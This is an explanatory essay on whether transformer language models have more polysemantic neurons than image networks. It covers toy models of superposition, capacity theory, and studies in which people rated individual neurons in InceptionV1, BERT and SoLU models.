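# Whether language models are more polysemantic than vision models

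## What a polysemantic neuron is and where the comparison began

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. A neuron, or unit, is one entry in that list, read just after the layer applies its nonlinear function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, would like each neuron to stand for one recognisable thing in the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons do and are called monosemantic, while polysemantic neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things.

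Polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If each neuron had one meaning, a researcher could read a weight as a simple fact, such as that wheels are evidence of a car. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

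Researchers first studied polysemantic neurons closely in networks that classify images. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic later studied networks that predict text, and wrote in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) that polysemanticity "seems especially severe in standard transformer language models". Several terms in that claim need to be defined before anyone can check it.

### Two neurons

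The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs into ImageNet categories. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows it responding to cats, foxes and cars. The technique in the title starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, so everything in the finished image is there because it helps activate the neuron. An extra term in the optimisation pushes several such images to differ from one another, and for unit 55 the results included animal faces and car bodies.

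Olah and colleagues listed the neuron's triggers as cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They did not think cats and cars share something that people overlook, because the optimised images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common shape. Elhage and colleagues could not completely rule out some deep commonality between a paw and the front of a car, but they found it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated things together.

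For text, the standard example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023). They trained a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

These two neurons show that polysemanticity occurs in both language and vision models, but they don't show where it is worse, even if the text neuron looks messier. Researchers picked both as illustrations, and they come from networks of very different size. InceptionV1, the vision model, has about 10,000 neurons, according to *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020).

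Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as "unrelated". InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right. Although the two kinds of picture look different, Olah and colleagues treat this neuron as a detector of one thing, a dog's head in any pose. The classification can also depend on how strongly a neuron responds to each thing. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, writes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that a neuron that fires very strongly for one thing and a bit for many others would probably still count as monosemantic.

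The "things" in all this are features. In ordinary use a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this part of the image contains a curve" or "this text is in base64" (an encoding of data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols). A stricter definition is hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tried three and settled firmly on none:

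- A feature is any function of the input. This is too loose, since "cat or car" would then be a feature and unit 55 would be monosemantic.
- A feature is a property that humans can understand. This leaves out whatever a network has discovered and people have not. It also makes any comparison between images and text depend on which of the two people find easier to read.
- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The authors wrote with this definition in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. It fits curve detectors well, because they turn up in one vision network after another. For the mixed contents of a polysemantic neuron it amounts to a guess about a larger network.

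### The networks

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights across an image. Each grid computes the same weighted sum at every position, and a nonlinearity called ReLU then sets negative results to zero. The output is a map of where in the image some pattern occurs, called a channel. Here, a "neuron" in a CNN means a whole channel, since one set of weights produces all of its values. Later layers combine the maps from earlier ones. For instance, a car detector in the middle of InceptionV1 adds up evidence for windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

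A transformer processes a sequence, which in a language model consists of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token.

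A transformer's neurons are in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, usually to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinearity to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The neurons are the entries right after the nonlinearity. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU as the nonlinearity; many transformers use GeLU, a smoother function of similar shape.

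A vision transformer, or ViT, applies the transformer architecture to images. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and treats the vectors as a sequence. Its MLP layers have neurons in the same sense that a language model's do. A ViT takes images as input, as InceptionV1 does, but shares its architecture with language models. This makes it the natural test case for separating the effects of input and architecture.

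### Why anyone expects one meaning per neuron

Where a network performs only additions and matrix multiplications on an activation vector, nothing singles out the vector's original coordinates as meaningful. An engineer could multiply the vector by any invertible matrix M, then by the inverse of M just before the next step. This would change the coordinates but not the network's behaviour.

A nonlinearity applied entry by entry removes that freedom. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result now depends on the choice of axes, and researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. There is also a reason for features to line up with these axes. If one neuron serves features A and B, its response to A depends on whether B is present, and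 the nonlinearity makes the mixture hard to undo. Giving each feature its own neuron avoids this problem, as Nanda explains in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, part of a series on open problems.

Elhage and colleagues give the neurons of CNNs and the MLP layers of transformers as their two examples of a privileged basis, so this argument by itself gives no reason to expect a difference between them. However, it applies to less of a transformer. Every activation in a CNN like InceptionV1 comes straight after a ReLU, while in a transformer only the activations inside the MLP layers follow such a function. The residual stream has no privileged basis (or, Nanda allows, only a very slight one), so it has no neurons that could be polysemantic. A statement about a language model's neurons therefore covers only part of the model, while one about InceptionV1's neurons covers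 the whole network.

The leading hypothesis for why polysemantic neurons form is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and a network could give each feature one of these. The features would then interfere, since the presence of one looks like a faint presence of others, but this does little harm if the features are rare and seldom occur together. With more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several.

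Olah and colleagues found a suggestive case in InceptionV1, where one neuron cleanly detects cars by their wheels and windows. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the network had already learned a separate car neuron, the mixing can't be put down to a failure to tell cars from dogs. However, superposition is a proposed cause of the observed polysemanticity, and neurons can be polysemantic without it.

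If features are directions that need not match neurons, researchers need some way to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that dictionary entry on the input. The entries are the SAE's latents. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the strengths, so that only a few latents are active at any one position. (Their number is the L0; a higher L0 means a less sparse code.) For their 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 latents. The researcher picks that size in advance, so the size of a dictionary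 is no count of the features in the network.

### The claim of 2022

*Softmax Linear Units* appeared in June 2022. Its authors had reverse-engineered small attention-only transformers but got stuck on MLP layers, and they identified polysemantic neurons as the underlying problem. The paper notes that earlier work had found such neurons in vision models too, and says the problem seems especially severe in language models. The paper gives this as an impression, without a measurement to support it. The experiment in which the authors rated neurons by eye covered only language models.

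Elhage and colleagues repeat the impression in a second passage of the paper, but in broader terms. They write that many neurons do not appear to correspond to understandable concepts, and that they found this especially true of transformer language models. They note that a neuron may be hard to understand because it mixes several features or because it tracks one feature for which people have no concept. So it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that the neurons they could not make sense of were mostly polysemantic.

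The group reported almost no progress on the early MLP layers of ordinary language models, despite significant effort. In InceptionV1, the early layers had been the easy part. Olah, a senior author of the 2022 paper, said in the 2020 talk that the vision team understood about 80% of early vision, and some 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. This contrast deserves some weight because a difference that large is probably at least partly real, but it doesn't directly compare polysemanticity. The team did not yet understand the other 7,000 neurons well, but that doesn't show how many meanings those neurons have, and the same talk listed "How widespread is polysemanticity?" among the open questions. The vision researchers had also spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, whereas work on language models had only just begun.

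Three months later, Elhage and colleagues similarly wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that clean neurons seem rare in large language models. Nanda's glossary describes the idea that neurons correspond to features as "mostly true of Inceptionv1" and "at best only slightly true for transformers". These statements don't independently confirm one another, since Olah is an author of *Zoom In* and of both 2022 papers, and Nanda is an author of *Softmax Linear Units*. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, makes only the weaker claim that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones.

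The larger difficulty is that the image networks were mostly CNNs. "Standard transformer language models" differ from them in being transformers and in being language models, and it's quite possible that the first difference alone explains any gap in polysemanticity. In the instalment of *200 COP in MI* on image models, Nanda also notes that InceptionV1 takes continuous input rather than discrete tokens, has no attention heads or residual stream, and classifies rather than generates. The networks differed in size too, with the largest model in *Softmax Linear Units* having 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Nanda listed vision transformers as an open problem, asking which methods for image models or language models would carry over and which would break.

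### More polysemantic in what sense

It is also unclear what "more" refers to in the 2022 sentence. The most natural reading is that a larger share of neurons are polysemantic, which is closest to the authors' complaint that "many" neurons behave this way. But "severe" could equally describe how many meanings a typical neuron has, and the theory of superposition suggests a third quantity, the number of features a layer represents per dimension.

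These measures can rank the same two layers in opposite orders. For example, an image layer of 100 neurons might have 80 with two meanings each and 20 with one, while a text layer of 100 neurons has 40 with ten meanings each and 60 with one. By share, the image layer is twice as polysemantic. By meanings per neuron, the text layer is more polysemantic, averaging 4.6 against 1.8. These counts don't determine the number of features per dimension in either layer, because one feature may show up in several neurons. If every meaning in the text layer is a separate feature, the layer holds 460 features in 100 dimensions, which is heavy superposition. But if each feature is spread over five neurons, there are only 92 features, and no superposition is needed.

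The three quantities also have to be measured differently. Measuring the share of polysemantic neurons takes only a yes or no for each neuron. Counting meanings per neuron requires a rule for where one meaning stops and the next begins, which is hard to set. Unit 55 was described as responding to cats, foxes and cars in 2017 and to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts in 2020, and a strict counter might list only animals and cars. Measuring features per dimension requires a complete list of what the layer represents, which nobody has for any realistic language or vision network.

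## What theory predicts from rare features and limited neurons

Nobody can list all the features of a realistic network, so some researchers build tiny networks and choose the features themselves. They can then see exactly when two features share a dimension or a neuron. The main finding is that rare features share dimensions or neurons more readily than common ones. If text features are rarer than image features, language models should therefore be more polysemantic, but only under certain other conditions.

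### Storing more features than dimensions

In the basic network of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues represent each input as a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature's number is 0 with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries, and the network then tries to rebuild the list from h:

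x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, or Wᵢ for short, is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Training looks for the W and b that minimise the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

loss = average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance measures how much a feature helps with the task. A network that classifies dog breeds gains a lot from detecting floppy ears and very little from detecting many other features.

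A network can give a feature its own dimension, make it share one, or leave it out. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, with importance falling by 30% from each feature to the next. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the five most important. As features became rarer, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. The less important features began to share first, and when features were rare enough, all of them did. A version without the final ReLU kept only the top five, however rare the features were.

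The explanation depends on how many features each input contains. When features are rare, nearly every input contains one or none, so errors on inputs with a single feature dominate the loss. Suppose only feature i is present. If its direction overlaps with that of feature j, the readout for j receives a false signal proportional to Wⱼ·Wᵢ. When the overlap is negative, the final ReLU sets this signal to zero. A negative bias can remove a small positive signal too, though it also shrinks the true signals a little. Without a ReLU, overlaps of either sign cause errors, and representing the extra features never lowers the loss.

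### Two features in one dimension

We can work out the smallest interesting case by hand. It has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each present with probability p = 1 − S and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when present. The model stores them in opposite directions along one dimension, as h = x₁ − x₂, then estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

If only the first feature is present, with value 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the readouts are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. The readouts are also correct when only the second feature is present. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, then h = 0.3, the readouts are 0.3 and 0, and both are off by 0.4. When both features are present, each readout is off by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the total squared error of the two readouts averages 1/3. Both features are present with probability p², so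 the expected squared error is p²/3.

The alternative is to drop x₂, which means storing x₁ perfectly and always outputting 0 for x₂. Since x₂ is present with probability p and its square averages 1/3 when it is present, the error is p/3. Sharing therefore has p times the error of dropping x₂, which is half as much at p = 0.5 and a hundredth as much at p = 0.01.

With equal importances, then, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping at any p below 1. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second 0.1, sharing gives a loss of (1 + 0.1) × p²/6, because it adds error to both features, while dropping the second gives a loss of 0.1 × p/3. With these fixed weights, sharing has the lower loss when p is below 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Above that, the second feature interferes with the first so often that dropping it is better. At p = 0.01, the loss from dropping it is about 18 times the loss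 from sharing.

The exact threshold depends on which alternatives we allow. If the network can output a constant for the dropped feature, the best constant is the feature's average, p/2, and the threshold falls to 0.16. A trained network can also find other weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for this case without biases. He found that when both features are common and important, the best network stores them in nearly the same direction and confuses them. For equal importances, this merged code beats the opposite-direction code once p exceeds 4/7. The general pattern still holds. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a grid of importances and sparsities and found sharp boundaries between the regions where the second feature was dropped, shared a dimension, or had one to itself.

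The nonlinear readout is essential here. In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a variant in which each feature is either present or absent. As the probability p that a feature is present shrinks, the ReLU readout recovers nearly all of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half of it at every p.

### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

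So far the theory describes dimensions rather than neurons. The vector h is a linear bottleneck and, like a transformer's residual stream, has no neurons. Its coordinates can still look polysemantic merely because of a rotation. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored along perpendicular axes. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap.

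Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a separate network with a ReLU in its hidden layer, and gave it something to compute. Its inputs range from −1 to 1, and it has to output the absolute value of each. ReLU neurons can do this simply, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but this takes two neurons per feature. The network had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. The authors judged by eye, from plots of the weights, how polysemantic each neuron was:

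| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | Each serves a single feature |
| 0.1 | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number are highly polysemantic and serve unimportant features |
| 0.01 and 0.003 | More are polysemantic, and they mix more features |
| 0.001 | All are highly polysemantic |

Many of these neurons had one large weight and several small ones, so they would look monosemantic to anyone who saw only their strongest activations.

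This network is the closest of the toy models to an MLP layer, but later work has made the conclusions drawn from it less certain. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than it could have by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, so the features seemed to be sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the target, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the task without the mixing. With squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half the features and ignored the other half, even though the features were sparse.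 With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

So rare features and too few neurons don't guarantee polysemantic neurons in a layer that computes something, because the task and the loss also matter. Language models and image classifiers normally train on a third loss, the log of the probability they give to the right answer, and it isn't obvious which of the two results carries over.

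### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. Two features in opposite directions of equal length have capacity 1/2 each, and three features spread at 120 degrees in a plane have 2/3 each. A dropped feature has capacity 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. (Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity and call it dimensionality.)

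In the best allocation, if two features share dimensions, a little more capacity for either one would reduce the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, shifting capacity from one to the other would lower the loss. Sharing is stable when capacity has diminishing returns, but when returns increase, the best allocation gives each feature a whole dimension or nothing.

Rarity determines which case applies. To show this, Scherlis and colleagues use a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, with fewer squaring neurons than there are features. For independent features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

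(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴ for these scaled features. The first sum measures the error in each feature's own contribution, and the second measures the error from false interactions between overlapping features. A high kurtosis gives the first sum more weight, so representing many features roughly becomes better than representing a few exactly.

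In this model, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis k is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. When k is above 3, features share if their importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a cutoff that depends on the total capacity. Less important features are not represented, and more important ones each get a full dimension. If a feature is present with probability p and uniform around zero when present, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so it can share only when p is below 0.6. The importances of features that share range from roughly λ/8 to λ at p = 0.1, and from about λ/90 to λ at p = 0.01.

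Being rare is one way for a feature to have high kurtosis. A feature that is always weakly present and occasionally very strong would also have high kurtosis, and would share neurons for the same reason. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold of 3 is specific to this model, which assumes independent, centred features and a squared loss.

The amount of sharing also varied with the network. Scherlis and colleagues compared their model with the basic model of Elhage and colleagues, using squaring, ReLU and GeLU as the nonlinearity. In every case, sharing appeared only when the features were sparse enough, but it occurred under a wider range of conditions in Elhage's model. With six features in three dimensions, features in that model shared dimensions even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

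The two models also arrange the shared features differently. With six equal features in three dimensions, each feature has capacity 1/2 in both models. Elhage's model tends to form separate pairs, so with suitably chosen axes each neuron would have only two meanings. The model of Scherlis and colleagues puts all the sharing features in one large group, and its neurons mix many of them whichever axes are chosen. The layers therefore differ in meanings per neuron, even though both hold two features per dimension. But the models also differ in their nonlinearity and in what they compute, so the comparison doesn't tell us whether a CNN or a transformer would share more.

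### Sharing with neurons to spare

Everything above assumes that the network has fewer dimensions than features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic by accident even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Its network resembles the basic one above, with an added penalty on the total size of the hidden activations that pushes each feature towards using a single neuron.

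Before training, the weights are random, so by chance each feature is slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the others. Training strengthens a feature's weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. The largest weight therefore keeps growing and the rest shrink to zero. If dogs and aeroplanes both start out best aligned with the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both.

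With m neurons, two given features have the same best neuron with probability 1/m. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) pairs share a best neuron. In half of these pairs, the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and only one stays on the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, the final ReLU can separate the features, and both stay. That leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 such neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations across that range fitted the formula well.

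However, each training input contained exactly one feature, so a shared neuron never caused an error. If features sometimes appeared together, sharing could cause errors, and presumably fewer collisions would survive training. Accidental sharing should then also be more common among rare features. This network's hidden activations can also be negative, unlike the output of a ReLU neuron, so the n²/4m figure may not apply to ordinary MLP layers.

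Noise may also cause polysemanticity. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, consider dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some neurons. A feature that depends on one neuron is lost when that neuron is switched off, so dropout favours spreading each feature over several neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not by itself evidence that the network had too few neurons.

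### The prediction for text and images

Marshall and Kirchner calculate that an ideal code needs roughly p dimensions for each feature that appears at a fraction p of positions. A layer whose features each appear at one position in ten would therefore hold about 10 features per dimension, while an otherwise identical layer whose features each appear at one in a hundred would hold about 100. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* come fairly close to this, except where they get stuck in simple arrangements such as pairs. So if text features are rarer than image features, text networks should share neurons more, other things equal.

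It is plausible but unproven that features are sparser in language than in images. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. They say that most positions in an image contain no curve, edge or dog's head, so visual features are sparse too, but they give no figure. A fair comparison would have to count features per position rather than per image, because features interfere with each other within a position. If dogs' heads appear in one photograph in ten, for example, they occupy fewer than a tenth of all positions, because each head covers only part of its photograph. Researchers have measured how rarely neurons fire in both kinds of network, but that is different from how rarely features occur.

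"Other things" covers a good deal:

- The number of useful features for each neuron. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks with more neurons also had more monosemantic ones.
- How importance is spread over the features, since a few dominant features will take whole dimensions whatever their rarity.
- Which features occur together.
- The nonlinearity, the loss and what the layer has to compute.
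- The details of training, including the initial weights, noise and penalties on weights or activations. *Engineering Monosemanticity* got more monosemantic neurons just by starting the biases at negative values, at no cost in performance on its task.

The first item may well differ between text and images in a way that strengthens the prediction. Suppose text has ten times as many features as images, but each is a tenth as common. The same number would then be present at any one position. Shi and colleagues cite a result from Garg and colleagues (2026) that the width a linear readout needs grows with roughly the square of the number of features present at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number. A text layer could therefore hold nearly ten times as many features as an image layer of the same width.

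Recent theory changes the predictions most by accounting for which features occur together. In the worked example, the loss from sharing is the probability that both features are present, divided by 3. This equals p²/3 only because the features are independent. If they always appeared together, the loss would be p/3, the same as from dropping one feature. If they never appeared together, the loss would be zero at any p. Elhage and colleagues had already found that their networks tended to pair features that exclude each other, which may be why polysemantic neurons combine such unlike things.

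*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the artificial features with real word statistics. It trained a network to compress and reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. The network gave similar directions to words that tend to occur together, and this overlap helped reconstruction because the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network's bottleneck is linear, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about neurons. But if MLP layers behave similarly, a neuron could respond to many features that all concern winter, and a person looking at it might well call it monosemantic. Heavy superposition would then produce less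 visible polysemanticity than the independent-feature models suggest, and the size of this difference could vary between text and images.

Weight decay can also change the amount of superposition while the data stay the same. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that smaller weight decay gave stronger superposition in toy networks with 1,000 features, some much more frequent than others. The result held when the feature frequencies fell more or less steeply. An image network and a language model trained with different weight decay could therefore differ in superposition even if their features were equally rare.

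Elhage and colleagues support their theory with two observations from real networks. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as the theory predicts if high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges. But in language models, they found that neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer distinguishes the meanings of a single token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and that such features are very rare. Both explanations are reasonable, but they inferred the rarity after seeing the polysemanticity. A real test would first measure how rare the features are, which again requires some way to list them.

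## What people see when they inspect single neurons

Because researchers have no list of features to check against, they have mostly judged polysemanticity by eye. They collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, called its top-activating examples, and judge whether these belong together. This work has produced convincing accounts of individual neurons in both image and language networks. It has also produced some counts of polysemantic neurons, but these depend heavily on how many examples people saw, how long they looked and what they had to decide.

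### Neurons in image networks

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) had crowd workers inspect the units of a CNN that recognises places. For each unit, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, named their common theme (such as "car" or "vertical lines") and marked the images that didn't fit. To check their attention, the task also required them to reject three images with strongly negative scores before submitting. A unit's precision was the share of images that fit the theme. Precision measures how consistent the top images are, but it can't distinguish a second meaning from noise. If 15 of 60 images don't fit "car", the precision is 75% whether those 15 all show cats or have nothing in common.

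Olah and colleagues investigated a few neurons of InceptionV1 much more thoroughly. They gathered seven kinds of evidence about its curve detectors. They generated images to excite a detector, and got curves. They checked the photographs on which it fires, drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and its neighbour took over. They also worked out from the incoming weights how a detector recognises curves, and confirmed that later neurons use its output to detect circles and spirals. They then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the copy behaved much like the original. They still allowed that the detectors might also fire, rarely or weakly, for some other kind of input.

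The team sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, such as line detectors and fur detectors. They studied few of these neurons closely and gave many only a few minutes. In the fifth layer, they had trouble describing some neurons that seemed to be early steps toward detecting animal body parts but still responded to many other things.

Some neurons in vision models made sense only after longer study. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that turned out to detect fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They say that a neuron that looks mysterious usually has a simple explanation. If so, a quick inspection will overstate how many image neurons are polysemantic.

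Inspecting single neurons can also miss features in the layers that look cleanest. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found more curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons there into parts with clearer meanings. So the early layers of InceptionV1 have some polysemantic neurons, even if fewer than the later layers.

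Elhage and colleagues reported that polysemantic neurons become more common with depth in InceptionV1, but they gave no percentages. An automatic score shows a similar pattern in the image network studied in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), where the median neuron in layer 4 scored as more polysemantic than three quarters of the neurons in layer 3.

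### Patterns in language models

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled neurons at random, which makes their numbers more useful than a collection of striking examples. Their language model was trained on Wikipedia articles and had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in all, and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each neuron most strongly. A graduate student in language processing then listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classified it as shallow (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a repeated topic).

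The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fit at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more typical of layers 10 to 16.

The figure of 3.6 patterns probably overstates the number of unrelated meanings among the top examples, because the patterns did not have to be unrelated and the beginning of a single sentence could count towards several. For example, a neuron in layer 6 fired on military texts that ended in "base" or "bases". An annotator could list the topic and the final word as two patterns, although the neuron may well be detecting one thing, a military base.

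Some of the patterns may also be accidents. Geva and colleagues thought it unlikely that three randomly drawn sentences would share a pattern, but they had only one annotator per neuron and did not report a test on random sentences. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, mixing 29 sets of ten random sentences with sets of top-activating ones. Two annotators looked for patterns without knowing which sets were random. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (52%), and both found one in 4 (14%).

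The main result of that study concerns BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues took one of these numbers at a time and looked for the sentences that made it largest, using four collections of text. Number 221 seemed to have an obvious meaning in each of the three collections they describe:

- Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
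- Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they described historical events and began with a date.
- Among sentences from novels, characters took objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Anyone who had used only the Quora questions would have reported that one of the neurons responds to song meanings.

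This could be polysemanticity, but Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which combine all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the random directions and 80% of the single numbers. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar. A clear theme among the top ten examples is thus weak evidence that a network uses that direction to represent the theme.

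The result doesn't transfer directly to MLP neurons. The 768 numbers come from BERT's final output rather than from just after a nonlinearity, so there was little reason to expect each to have a single meaning. The study still supports using several kinds of text, and presumably several kinds of image, since a network that groups similar photographs could produce the same illusion.

### The SoLU ratings

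*Softmax Linear Units*, the paper that called polysemanticity especially severe in language models, also contains a blinded experiment on how often people can interpret their neurons. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a different nonlinearity would make the neurons clearer. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each entry of a layer by that entry's share in a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1 and gives most of the weight to the largest:

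SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large entries suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that sits on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread over four neurons shrinks, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should encourage the network to put each feature on its own neuron.

"Softmax Linear Units" examined 60 neurons from each of ten models, with one ordinary model and one SoLU model trained at each of five depths (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). Some of its authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with tokens shaded by how strongly the neuron fired on them. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music,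 explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, they marked 33% and 42%. They rated 60 neurons per model, so the gap between the two 64-layer models is about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in two minutes. If that is right, a larger model could score worse without being more polysemantic.

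The SoLU models also had an extra normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activations after the nonlinearity. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers rated 60 more neurons from a 16-layer model with the normalisation but not SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

One rater accepted about 20% of the neurons in the ordinary models as interpretable, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. When the raters discussed the disagreement afterwards, it seemed that the strict one had been less willing to ignore weak activations. A difference in standards between colleagues on one project was therefore enough to halve the share of neurons counted as interpretable in the ordinary models.

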